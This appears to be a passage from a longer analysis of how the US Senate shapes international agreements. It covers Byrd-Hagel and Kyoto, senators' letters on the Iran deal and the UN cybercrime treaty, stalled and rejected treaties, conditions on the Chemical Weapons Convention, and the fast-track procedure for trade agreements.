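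The *bluff* explanation drops the assumption that negotiators know what can pass. On this account, foreign delegations thought senators were posturing to help the American team, and the administration thought it could fix the text later. One German interviewee said that most delegations had overestimated the President's power over the Senate. Another said that parliaments pass resolutions all the time without governments paying attention. Other interviewees doubted that anyone had been so naive, and an American said that 67 senators would have had to change sides. The minimum was actually 62, if all 100 senators voted and the five who missed the 1997 vote supported the treaty, but a shift of that size was hardly more likely.

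The administration more plausibly believed that the text could be fixed later. One American interviewee said it had expected side agreements with large developing countries to win over the Senate. It signed a day after Argentina's announcement, which fits that account.

According to the *ambition* explanation, European governments looked beyond the agreement's immediate merits. They preferred a strong agreement without the United States to a weak one with it, and expected the Americans to join eventually. Some German interviewees said that they could not have gone home with a weak text. The protocol could also take effect without the United States, because it needed ratification by only 55 countries, including industrialised countries that produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon emissions. But most interviewees remembered American participation as essential. One asked why the Europeans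 would have conceded so much on emissions trading if they had been content to lose the United States.

The *appearance* explanation drops the assumption that negotiators have no preferences of their own. In this account, Clinton and Vice President Al Gore had given up on the Senate and wanted an agreement that would make them look active on climate change. Interviewees reported that the American delegation had refused to accept a cut below 1990 levels until Gore arrived in Kyoto and told it to be more flexible. A German took this to mean that the Europeans could get a deal on their own terms. Several Americans said that the White House had no plan for getting the treaty through the Senate.

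Other interviewees called this explanation cynical. They thought Clinton and Gore were sincere, and noted that the administration kept looking for a version that could pass and ran a task force to promote the issue at home. It is also hard to see why a White House that wanted to blame Republicans never forced them to vote. One American who defended Clinton said that the President signed the treaty because it seemed right, with no intention of submitting it. On both this account and the cynical one, the signature mattered to the President even without ratification.

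Hovi and colleagues concluded that the appearance explanation had the most support, although it was also the most disputed. The bluff explanation had somewhat less support and the ambition explanation far less. They based this ranking on their overall impression rather than a count. The interviewees were recalling events from about ten years earlier and often guessing at other people's motives, and none came from a developing country.

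That last gap matters because the text failed over developing countries' refusal. One German interviewee said the Senate had spoken too late to have a real effect on the outcome. If no agreement that met the first condition was available in December 1997, the administration could only leave without a deal or accept one that the Senate would reject. The Foreign Service Journal describes the choice this way and says the administration accepted the deal hoping to overcome opposition later. The administration could therefore have understood the Senate's position and still accepted the deal, if it preferred an unratified agreement to a failed conference.

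### How much the resolution changed

The United States signed the protocol despite the resolution, and the Senate already had the power that kept the protocol from being submitted to it. The protocol would probably have failed there even without the resolution, because it set no commitments for China and many senators came from states that depended on coal, oil, manufacturing or farming.

The evidence that the resolution improved the American bargaining position is mixed. Byrd said in 2003 that it had strengthened the negotiators' position, and a German interviewee agreed that the Americans used it as a bargaining chip, especially to win flexibility in how countries could meet their targets. But Senator Jeff Bingaman pointed out in the debate before the vote that the administration's proposal already included market mechanisms, so the resolution may have helped to secure them but was not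 their source. Developing countries did not move at all on the one concession that senators had specified.

The clearest effects of the Byrd-Hagel resolution came afterwards. It set a public test that the Clinton administration had to pass before submitting the protocol, which helps to explain the effort spent on Argentina. It also gave Bush a bipartisan justification for rejecting the protocol. Susan Biniaz, a former State Department lawyer who worked on the climate talks from the start, writes in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel* (2018) that the resolution shaped the approach of the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations.

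The resolution's influence on Bush is hard to separate from his own views. A Columbia Law School summary confirms that his administration wanted an agreement with commitments from major developing countries, especially China. But Bush had opposed Kyoto during the 2000 campaign, and after taking office he also abandoned a promise to limit carbon dioxide from domestic sources, a step the resolution did not require.

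The resolution's influence also faded, though nobody repealed it. The words "or thereafter" covered every later agreement under the climate convention, yet Biniaz found that the resolution apparently played no part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in the Paris Agreement of 2015. One likely reason is that Paris, unlike Kyoto, asks every country for an emissions plan, so the resolution's first condition was less useful to opponents of Paris. Another is that only 15 of the 95 senators who voted for the resolution were still in the Senate when President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave.

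### A letter to a foreign government

Legislators can write a letter in their own words and send it at any time without a committee, debate or vote, but the signatories speak only for themselves.

On 9 March 2015, 47 of the Senate's 54 Republicans published an open letter to the leaders of Iran. Tom Cotton, a first-year senator from Arkansas, organised it. The United States and five other powers were then negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The senators wrote that President Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain, and that they would regard any deal without Congress's approval as a mere executive agreement. They added that the next President could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen" and a later Congress could change its terms. The letter did not list terms that the senators would accept.

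Forty-seven senators were more than enough to defeat a treaty, but the administration did not intend to submit one. Secretary of State John Kerry told a Senate committee two days later that the talks were not about a legally binding plan. So the senators threatened the deal's durability instead, a threat Iran could verify in American law.

Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and replied that a later president who revoked the deal would violate international law. Vice President Joe Biden called the letter beneath the dignity of the Senate. Critics objected mainly that the senators had gone around the President to address an adversary during the talks.

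The letter did not stop the deal. Congress passed a law giving itself time to review the deal, and the governments concluded it in July 2015. President Trump withdrew in May 2018. The senators had correctly described how a president could do this, but there is little reason to think their letter caused it, because Trump had campaigned against the deal. Such a warning may also change the other side's demands, since a government that expects an agreement to last only a few years has good reason to seek its benefits early and keep its own concessions easy to reverse.

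### A letter to the administration

The second letter came from six members of the President's own party. On 29 October 2024 Democratic senators Tim Kaine, Jeff Merkley, Ed Markey, Chris Van Hollen, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the Biden administration about the UN Convention against Cybercrime, a treaty that Russia had first proposed in 2017. They addressed the letter to the Secretaries of State and Commerce, the Attorney General and the national security adviser, according to The Record's *Six senators tell Biden administration UN cybercrime treaty must be changed*.

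The senators' main objection was surveillance. Governments that join the treaty must empower their police to obtain stored electronic data and must share data with one another. The senators thought the safeguards relied too much on each country's own law, and they feared that Russia and China would use the treaty to justify censorship and repression. In the text published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, they commended the administration's efforts to improve the treaty but called it a serious threat to privacy, security, freedom of expression and AI safety.

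The concern about AI safety arose from the treaty's rules on hacking, which require countries to make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission. The senators objected that the treaty has no exception for researchers who look for security flaws in good faith. People outside AI companies test AI systems in a similar way, sometimes without the company's permission. Technology firms made the same argument a few weeks later in the Software & Information Industry Association's *Industry Letter UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2024), where they warned that Articles 7 to 10 do not require criminal intent and could undermine AI safety. The treaty allows countries to require dishonest intent before treating unauthorised access as a crime, but does not oblige them to. Senators can object to a treaty because of its effects on AI even when the treaty is about something else.

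Six senators from the President's party can make a treaty much harder to approve, though they cannot block it alone. Fifty-one senators then caucused with the Democrats. If all 100 senators voted and the whole caucus supported the treaty, it would need 16 Republican votes to reach 67. If the six voted against it, it would need 22.

The senators wrote too late to change the text, which a UN committee had already finalised. They could still influence whether the United States supported the treaty, signed it or attached its own interpretation. GZERO Media's *Biden will support a UN cybercrime treaty* reported that the administration decided to support it anyway. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The U.S. and UN Cybercrime Convention* quotes the official explanation that the United States would join the consensus to move the process forward and seek "further clarifications and interpretive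 guidance". Insurance Journal (2024) reported that US ratification was highly unlikely without further steps.

The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024. When it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, more than 60 countries signed, but the United States did not. A new administration had taken office by then, so the decision is weak evidence of how much influence the six Democrats had.

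## Refusal, delay and conditions in the Senate

Through resolutions and letters, senators can only warn a President what they may do. Once the President submits a treaty, the Senate can leave it without a vote, reject it or approve it, usually with conditions. Most treaties, such as those on tax or extradition, pass with little argument. The contested treaties below, on the environment, weapons and new technology, are good evidence of how senators stop or change a treaty, but not of how often they do so.

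### Delay: the Biodiversity Convention

The Convention on Biological Diversity commits its members to conserve species and ecosystems, use them sustainably and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. It opened for signature in June 1992, and President George H. W. Bush refused to sign. The State Department objected to the funding rules, the treatment of biotechnology and a text that presented patents as an obstacle to sharing technology. Claiborne Pell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reprinted the department's statement in the Congressional Record with letters from industry (*Convention on Biological Diversity*, 1994).

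The Clinton administration shared these concerns but expected the convention to take effect with or without the United States, so it looked for acceptable terms for joining. Merck, a drug company, brought together six people from industry, environmental groups and research organisations, who drafted a statement of how the United States would interpret the disputed articles. President Clinton signed on 4 June 1993. In November the administration asked the Senate to approve the convention with seven understandings that answered the Bush administration's objections. The drug and biotechnology trade associations, which had opposed the convention, now supported it.

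In return for its support, the Biotechnology Industry Organization wanted an assurance that the United States would withdraw if other members interpreted the convention in ways that weakened patents. It also wanted the government to oppose any biosafety protocol, a further agreement on handling genetically modified organisms, because it expected such a protocol to serve politics rather than science.

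The committee approved the convention by 16 votes to 3 on 11 July 1994. On 5 August, 35 senators asked the majority leader to delay the debate until the administration had answered their questions. The State Department answered three days later, and three cabinet secretaries sent a further memorandum after talks with ranchers and farmers. The objections continued. Kay Bailey Hutchison (1994), in *Opposing Consideration of the Convention on Bio-Diversity*, a Texas Republican, and several colleagues set them out on 30 September:

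- The text was unfinished. It left the voting rules, the funding arrangements and the list of countries that would pay to a conference of the parties that November.
- Later protocols might bind the United States without coming to the Senate.
- The convention allows no reservations, so Hutchison thought that any American statement of disagreement would have no effect once it was in force.
- Foreign officials or American courts might use the convention to restrict grazing, building and other uses of private and public land.

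The objection about reservations was a valid criticism of the administration's plan, because an understanding does not release a country from anything the text requires. Some of the other fears were far-fetched, such as a claim Pell reported that the convention would force Americans to worship nature.

The 35 senators opposing the convention had asked only for delay, but 35 are enough to block a treaty, so a majority leader with days left in the session had little reason to call a vote. Pell noted that the Senate was already dealing with up to five motions to cut off debate on other business. *Executive Calendar* (Hackett, 1994), the Senate's list of pending treaties, still included the convention on 1 December. The convention then went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, chaired from January 1995 by Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican who had argued against it. The full Senate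 has never voted on it.

Biotechnology remained a point of dispute. Henry Miller's *Biodiversity Treaty* called the convention a bad deal for American consumers, scientists and industry, although the trade associations supported it. Opponents had also argued that the United States would have more influence if it withheld approval, since it could attend meetings as an observer and was expected to be the largest donor. In 2000 the members adopted a biosafety protocol, which the industry had wanted the government to prevent. American officials could argue over its terms but could not vote.

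### Delay: the Law of the Sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982, sets rules for navigation, coastal waters and mining on the deep seabed. President Reagan refused to sign it because of the mining rules, which would have limited production and shared profits through an international fund. Governments rewrote those rules in a separate agreement in 1994.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement on implementing the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but not the convention itself, which had closed for signature a decade earlier. To join the convention, it would have to take a separate step called accession. President Clinton sent both texts to the Senate in October 1994. Newspaper accounts of the signing differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservative Opposition Leaves U.N. Accord in Dry Dock* says that the United States signed the treaty in 1994, while the Washington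 Examiner's *Sea Treaty all but dead, 34 GOP senators oppose* says that it never has.

Helms blocked them until he retired in 2003. His successor as the committee's leading Republican, Richard Lugar of Indiana, supported the convention, and on 25 February 2004 the committee recommended it by 19 votes to 0 (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Conservative groups asked hundreds of thousands of activists to lobby their senators, and the Republican majority leader never scheduled a vote. President George W. Bush urged the Senate to act in May 2007. The committee approved the convention again that October, by 17 votes to 4, but the Democratic majority leader did not schedule a vote either.

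The Obama administration tried again in 2012, with support from the Navy and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. That July two Republican senators, Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte, announced that they would vote no, calling the convention too broad and ambiguous. This brought the number of declared opponents to 34. IPS's *U.S.: Republicans Sink Law of the Sea Ratification for Now* (2012) reported that their announcement had in effect halted the effort. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's page on the treaty, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, dates the committee's last action to 28 June 2012.

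American governments have meanwhile followed most of the convention, except on mining, as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through general practice. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. Elisabeth Braw (2026), in *Mining without rules*, argues that the order is contrary to the convention and may breach customary law, and that foreign insurers and companies may refuse to take part. The outcome will help show how much harm delay does. If mining companies can raise money and sell minerals on American permits alone, staying outside the convention will have hurt them little.

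The United States has also signed but not ratified the High Seas Treaty, a newer oceans agreement that provides for protected areas in international waters. It took effect in January 2026, nearly three years after governments agreed on its text. The National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026) reports that the treaty had 86 parties by March 2026, including China.

### Refusal: the nuclear test ban

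The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, on 24 September 1996, and he submitted it to the Senate a year later, according to Congressional Digest's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). Helms refused to hold hearings on it until Clinton also submitted the Kyoto Protocol and changes to a missile defence treaty. Democratic senators demanded a vote for two years. At the end of September 1999 the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, offered to hold one within about two weeks, and they accepted although they did not yet have the votes to win.

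Congress then held three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee. The hearings dealt with two questions, according to the Arms Control Association, a group that supports such treaties.

**Could the United States detect cheating?** The treaty set up a worldwide network of monitoring stations and allowed on-site inspections. Opponents argued that a country could hide a very small explosion, or muffle a larger one by setting it off in an underground cavity. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would be of little military use, and that the network would add to what American intelligence could already detect.

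One question was whether the United States could keep its own nuclear weapons reliable without testing them. The government had begun to replace tests with computer simulation and laboratory experiments, a programme called stockpile stewardship. The programme was new, and the heads of the weapons laboratories told senators that its main tools would take years to complete.

An article by an opponent of the treaty, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999), called Lugar's decision to vote no the "kiss-of-death". Few Republicans knew more about arms control or were more willing to support it, so his position mattered in the way that Kreps and colleagues' theory of the sceptical endorser predicts. Lugar doubted that the treaty would be effective and complained that the Senate was taking it up too abruptly.

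By then supporters wanted to postpone the vote. Leaders of both parties tried to agree on a delay, most likely until 2001, when Clinton would have left office, but the talks collapsed on the day of the vote. According to the reprinted article, some opponents preferred to vote because postponement would have left the United States under some obligation not to test. International law expects a country that has signed a treaty not to act against its purpose before deciding on ratification, and most Republicans thought this treaty harmful.

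The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, so it lacked even a simple majority. *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), from the US government's overseas information service (USIS), reports that four Republicans voted for the treaty. Robert Byrd, the Democrat who had led the resolution on Kyoto, voted "present". Lott had refused Byrd 15 minutes to speak before an earlier procedural vote that day.

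No one can know how a slower process would have ended. The objections about verification were serious, and supporters were nearly twenty votes short. But several senators who voted no had been willing to postpone the vote, so probably fewer had permanently rejected a test ban than the margin suggests. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) found a consensus among Republican opponents that the United States should continue its own moratorium on testing and that the Senate could approve a test ban in the future.

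The vote had more effect abroad than on American testing. The United States had not tested since 1992 and kept to its moratorium for at least another 25 years. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, ratify it. The text went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, where a later President could ask the Senate to consider it again. Joseph Biden, then a senator, predicted in the closing debate that rejection would mean "ending the regime of arms control", according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). In 2010, as Vice President, he helped win approval for a new treaty with Russia.

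### Consent with conditions: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production and possession of chemical weapons. An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects military sites and commercial chemical plants. The United States signed the convention on 13 January 1993. On 17 April 1997, twelve days before it was due to take effect, the Senate arranged to take it out of the Foreign Relations Committee, which Jesse Helms chaired.

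The draft resolution of ratification for the Chemical Weapons Convention had 33 conditions. Supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 of them, which the Senate adopted together. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* describes the other five as "killer" conditions that would have prevented the President from ratifying. A speech by Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, in the Congressional Record (1997) indicates what opponents wanted. Grams argued that Russia should ratify before the United States, that countries such as Libya, Syria, Iraq and North Korea had to take part, and that the United States should refuse inspectors from states like Iran. No President could have got Russia to ratify and those countries to join within days. The Senate dropped all five conditions and approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26.

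The convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the Senate made its conditions binding on the President instead. In its resolution, the U.S. Senate (1997) also insisted on the right to attach reservations whatever the convention provided, and urged negotiators not to accept such a ban again. It quoted Henry Cabot Lodge, a senator from a century earlier, who had described Senate amendments as a late stage of the negotiation.

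#### Inspections and company secrets

The convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites and for challenge inspections, in which one member asks the organisation to search a suspicious site in another member country at short notice. The inspected country may not refuse a challenge inspection and must give access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival. Four of the Senate's conditions affect inspections in the United States.

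Condition 28 requires a search warrant if the owner of a site withholds consent. The government needs only an administrative warrant from a magistrate for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, based on probable cause and describing the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Another government's suspicion might not convince a judge that there is probable cause, especially if it rested on secret intelligence. The United States could then owe its treaty partners an inspection that its own courts would not allow, and inspections of AI facilities would raise the same problem.

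Condition 18 forbids sending samples collected in the United States to any laboratory abroad. Companies feared that a sample might reveal how they made a product. The condition means that other members must rely on laboratories in the United States even when it is the country under suspicion.

Condition 16 deals with leaks. If the President finds that an employee of the organisation wilfully disclosed an American company's confidential information and caused a financial loss, several steps follow:

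1. The President tells Congress within 30 days.
2. The organisation's head has 270 days from then to waive the employee's legal immunity, so that the company can sue.
3. If that does not happen, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution until it does or until the company is satisfied with the outcome.

Another condition capped the contribution at $25 million a year, before adjustment for inflation and some verification costs, so the penalty could reach about $12.5 million a year.

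Condition 9 requires the President to certify every year that the convention's limits on the most dangerous chemicals are not significantly harming legitimate chemical, biotechnology and drug companies.

Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, accepted all 28 conditions the day after the vote. The law Congress passed in October 1998 to carry out the convention repeated the ban on sending samples abroad. It also let the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which the convention does not allow. Inspections of American commercial plants did not start until 2000. It is harder to judge how much the warrant rule weakened the convention, because no member requested a challenge inspection anywhere during the first 25 years. The sample ban and the power of refusal may have done more damage as precedents, since a government with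 something to hide can ask for the same treatment.

#### Control over later changes

Other conditions gave the Senate a continuing role. The President must submit any formal amendment to the convention as a new treaty. Adding a chemical to the controlled lists needs no Senate vote, so the lists can change as the technology does. But the President must notify the Foreign Relations Committee within 10 days of a proposed addition, report on its likely effect on industry and consult the Senate before the organisation's Executive Council acts on it, which gives senators time to object. These conditions address the complaint senators had made about the Biodiversity Convention, that approval would be a "blank check".

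### New START

The United States and Russia signed New START on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules and restored the on-site inspections that had ended when an earlier treaty expired in December 2009. The main objections concerned missile defence, the condition of the American arsenal, and Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover.

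Republicans proposed deleting a sentence in the treaty's preamble that linked offensive weapons to missile defence. The amendment could have reopened the negotiation with Russia, and the Senate defeated it by 59 votes to 37. Senators addressed the same concern in the resolution of ratification, which recorded the American view that the treaty put no new limits on missile defence apart from a ban on converting certain launchers. The resolution also required the President, as a condition, to seek talks with Russia on short-range weapons within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The condition did not bind Russia, and no agreement followed.

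The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010, after the midterm elections but before the new senators took their seats. With all 100 senators voting, the 58 members of the Democratic caucus needed nine Republicans to reach 67 votes. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty, one fewer than the caucus would have needed in January, when it shrank to 53 members.

### Two agreements on industrial gases

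The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) common in refrigerators and aerosols in the 1980s. The United States signed it in September 1987, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 the following March. American producers supported international limits even though developing countries that used small amounts of these chemicals had ten more years to comply. The Clean Air Act already allowed the government to regulate CFCs, environmentalists had sued to make it do so, and companies preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors.

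In October 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that had replaced CFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. A group of Republicans asked President Trump to send the amendment to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). President Biden sent it in November 2021.

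Congress had by then passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, which requires an 85 per cent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. The Environmental Protection Agency found that the law and the Kigali Amendment had nearly identical lists of chemicals and followed the same schedule. In *Treaty Document No. 117-1*, Shelley Moore Capito (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate's environment committee, supported ratification because, with the law in place, it required no new legislation and gave the agency no new power.

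The main argument against the amendment concerned China, which counts as a developing country under the protocol and so has later deadlines. *The Kigali Amendment Places America at a Competitive Disadvantage* (Office of Senator Lee, 2022) gives the speech in which Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, argued that American taxpayers would be subsidising Chinese companies. Lee and Dan Sullivan of Alaska proposed a declaration that China is not a developing country, and a condition that the Secretary of State formally ask the protocol's members to remove China from their list of developing countries. All 96 senators present voted for this on 21 September 2022. The Senate then approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed.

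The same 96 senators took part in both votes, so all 27 opponents had first voted for the statement on China, including its sponsors, Lee and Sullivan. The statement may have helped some of the 21 Republicans who voted yes to defend their votes at home, though this cannot be confirmed from the roll calls.

### Industry support, equal duties and existing law

People often explain why some treaties pass and others fail by citing three conditions: American industry supports the treaty, rival countries accept equal duties, and American law already requires what the treaty would. The table compares these conditions with the seven treaties that Presidents submitted.

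| Treaty | Industry support | Equal duties for rivals | US law already in place | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | No | Yes, power to regulate | Approved |
| Biodiversity Convention | Drug and biotechnology firms for, many ranchers against | No, richer countries pay | Yes, in the administration's view | No vote |
| Law of the Sea | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No vote |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, from large producers | Yes | Partly; a 1985 law required destruction of the stockpile | Approved |
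| Test ban | Not a major factor | Yes, but hard to verify | No, only a moratorium | Rejected |
| New START | Not a major factor | Yes | No | Approved |
| Kigali Amendment | Yes | No | Yes | Approved |

Industry support looks close to necessary for the Senate to approve treaties that regulate private companies, but it is not enough. All three approved treaties of this kind had it, as did the two that never reached a vote. The Chamber of Commerce supported one of those two, the Law of the Sea, and drug companies supported the other, the Biodiversity Convention. Ranchers and landowners opposed the Biodiversity Convention. They cared more about it than the drug companies did and were concentrated in western states with two senators each.

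Whether a treaty imposes equal duties on all countries explains Senate votes less well than senators' speeches suggest. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously and the Kigali Amendment comfortably, although both gave developing countries more time to comply. It rejected the nuclear test ban, which bound every member equally. Its opponents doubted that rivals would keep the same promise, so verification may matter more than equality in arms control. Unequal duties remain a powerful objection when compliance is expensive, as it would have been under Kyoto. Cutting emissions from the whole economy costs far more than replacing one refrigerant with another.

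Existing law helped Kigali a great deal, but how specific the law was also mattered. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Diversity Treaty* notes that officials also regarded existing American law as sufficient for the biodiversity convention. Opponents did not believe this, because the convention's wording was vague and its members could add to it later. Senators considering Kigali, however, could compare the treaty's schedule with one in a law they had passed themselves.

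A fourth explanation is that the Senate approves treaties when staying out would bring quick and visible losses. Putnam's theory predicts this pattern, and it fits these cases better, though a pattern found after the event in seven well-known treaties is weak evidence. All four approved treaties fit it. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict trade with non-members, and Kigali will do so from 2033. Without New START, the United States could not inspect Russia's missiles. The other three treaties were easier to do without. The Navy could sail under customary law, Merck already had its own agreement to collect samples in Costa Rica, and the moratorium on testing could continue without a treaty.

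### The Moon Agreement: opposition before the technology

Senators can also stop a treaty before the President signs it. The Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1979, declared the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind". It required its members to set up an international system to govern mining once mining was about to become feasible. American astronauts had last visited the Moon in 1972, and nobody was close to mining it.

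The L5 Society, a group of a few thousand people who wanted to build settlements in space, feared that the Moon Agreement would discourage private investment and limit the freedom of future settlers. In the autumn of 1979 it hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who was already lobbying against the mining rules in the draft Law of the Sea convention. The National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a history of space activism written in the 1980s, describes how Ratiner trained the society's volunteers to brief congressional staff, testified in the House and gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff a draft letter.

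On 30 October 1979 the committee's chairman, the Democrat Frank Church, and its senior Republican, Jacob Javits, wrote to the Secretary of State opposing the agreement, as the Multinational Monitor (1980) reported. The State Department suspended plans to sign, and an interagency group began a review.

A Senate subcommittee held hearings on the Moon Treaty in July 1980. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), the L5 Society's own account, summarises both sides. The State Department's legal adviser said that the treaty did not forbid commercial mining before an international system was set up, and did not oblige the United States to join that system if it disliked it. Ratiner answered that companies would not invest based on that interpretation when most other countries understood "common heritage" differently. Ratiner proposed that the United States refuse to sign until governments had defined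 the term in a separate protocol, but admitted doubting that they could agree on one.

Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, expressed "massive indifference" to the agreement but preferred to wait until an activity was feasible before making rules for it. He argued that rules written too early might fail to protect national interests that nobody could yet foresee. But once an activity is feasible, the companies and countries that lead in it have more to lose from rules, and opposition is likely to be stronger. In this case, though, opponents organised well before there was an industry to protect.

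The L5 Society claimed the result as its victory. The history gives it less credit, although the organisation that publishes the history grew partly out of the society. According to the history, members of Congress acted mainly because they opposed similar rules for the seabed, and support for the agreement was weak and unorganised. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reported that large aerospace companies had also attacked the agreement in advertisements. The society probably affected the timing, by getting senators to object before a US signature rather than after one. President Reagan's election in November 1980 then ended any prospect of signing. The agreement took effect in 1984 for the few countries that had ratified it, and no country that launches its own astronauts has joined.

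### How long the treaties took

The years in the table run from signature, or from adoption where the United States did not sign, to the Senate's vote or to December 2026. They include any time before a President submitted the agreement to the Senate. The Kigali Amendment took five years to reach the Senate and another ten months to get a vote.

| Treaty | Signature | Senate outcome | Years elapsed | Main objection |
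|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Agreement | Never; adopted December 1979 | Not submitted | 47, unsigned | International control of mining |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | Approved 83–0, March 1988 | 0.5 | None that decided votes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | Approved 74–26 with 28 conditions, April 1997 | 4.3 | Verification and inspections |
| Biodiversity Convention | June 1993 | Committee 16–3 in 1994; no floor vote | 33, pending | Vague text and property rights |
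| Law of the Sea | July 1994, revised mining rules only | Committee 19–0 in 2004 and 17–4 in 2007; no floor vote | 32, pending | Breadth and seabed mining rules |
| Test ban | September 1996 | Rejected 48–51, October 1999 | 3.1 | Verification and weapon reliability |
| New START | April 2010 | Approved 71–26, December 2010 | 0.7 | Missile defence |
| Kigali Amendment | Adopted October 2016 | Approved 69–27 with a statement on China, September 2022 | 5.9 | China's later deadlines |

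## Trade agreements and the fast-track bargain

Unlike the treaties above, trade agreements normally need only a majority in each house. Between 1985 and 2020 the United States concluded 16 comprehensive free trade agreements, which remove tariffs on nearly all trade between the partners, and Congress passed a law approving each one.

Congress usually approves major trade agreements by a vote of both houses rather than through the Senate's treaty process, mainly because the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose tariffs and regulate foreign commerce. A treaty would leave the House out of decisions on both. A large trade agreement also usually requires changes to American law, on subjects from customs procedure to patents, so the House would have to vote anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements*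 (2025), scholars and policymakers broadly accept approval by both houses, but many doubt that a President can make a trade agreement on presidential authority alone.

Courts have rarely ruled on whether the president can make trade agreements without Congress. In 1953 a federal appeals court struck down an executive agreement meant to keep Canadian potatoes from being sold as food in the United States, reasoning that only Congress can regulate foreign commerce. But the government had also ignored a procedure Congress had set for limiting food imports, so the court may not have needed the broader argument.

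### The failures that led to fast track

In 1934 Congress let the President negotiate with other countries and cut American tariffs by up to half without a further vote, as the Congressional Research Service notes. This arrangement worked as long as agreements dealt only with tariffs.

The Truman administration wanted a broader International Trade Organization, with rules on employment, cartels and commodity prices as well as trade. Governments finished its charter at Havana in 1948, and Truman (1949) asked Congress to authorise American membership. Congress never voted on the charter. Some business groups opposed it because they wanted protection from imports, and others because it allowed too many exceptions to free trade. According to Toye's *The International Trade Organization*, domestic opposition led the administration to give up by the end of 1950.

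Officials may also have been protecting the President's existing authority to cut tariffs. The U.S. State Department's *Concern of the Department of State regarding the renewal by the Congress*, a set of papers from November and December 1950, covers both the decision on the organisation and the coming renewal of that authority. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a narrower agreement from 1947, survived without a vote in Congress. *Creating a Multilateral Trading System, 1943–1950* attributes its survival to Congress's recognition that open trade served American interests, despite some concern about the executive's action.

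The same problem returned in the Kennedy Round of 1964 to 1967. Congress had authorised tariff cuts but no agreements on non-tariff barriers. The Congressional Research Service (2003) recounts that the administration negotiated on two such barriers anyway. One was the American Selling Price, the customs rule that set the duty on certain imports according to the high price of the competing American product. Congress later refused to abolish it. The other concerned dumping, the sale of goods abroad below their normal price. Congress passed a law that gave existing American statutes precedence over the new dumping code. When the next round opened in 1973, with non-tariff barriers high on the agenda, foreign governments had good reason to doubt American promises about them.

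### The bargain of 1974

Congress responded with the Trade Act of 1974. Under it, the President accepts conditions during the negotiation, and Congress in return gives up amendments and delay when the agreement comes to a vote. Later laws kept this structure and added conditions. Under the most recent one, from 2015, an agreement went through these steps:

1. Congress set negotiating objectives in the law itself.
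2. The President notified Congress at least 90 days before starting talks.
3. Officials consulted the trade committees and a congressional advisory group during the talks.
4. The President gave 90 days' notice before signing and published the text at least 60 days before signing.
5. After signing, the President sent Congress the final text and a draft bill that approved the agreement and made the necessary changes to American law.
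6. Both houses voted on that bill, without amendments, within a combined limit of 90 days in session.

A trade agreement could not take effect unless its implementing bill became law, and Congress could withdraw the fast-track vote if the President failed to consult it. In practice, congressional committees helped write the bill before the President submitted it, in informal sessions that imitated the normal amendment process.

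Fast track limits debate, which lets an agreement pass the Senate by a simple majority. A bill to renew fast track can be debated without that limit, so 41 senators can hold it up. Senators who expect to be in the minority on a future agreement have their best chance to influence it when the law comes up for renewal. The 2015 law passed the Senate with exactly 60 votes.

The bargain does not firmly bind either side. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department holds that the President may decline the quick vote and negotiate with other aims. Congress's promise of a quick vote is a rule of procedure, and each house can change its own rules at any time by majority vote.

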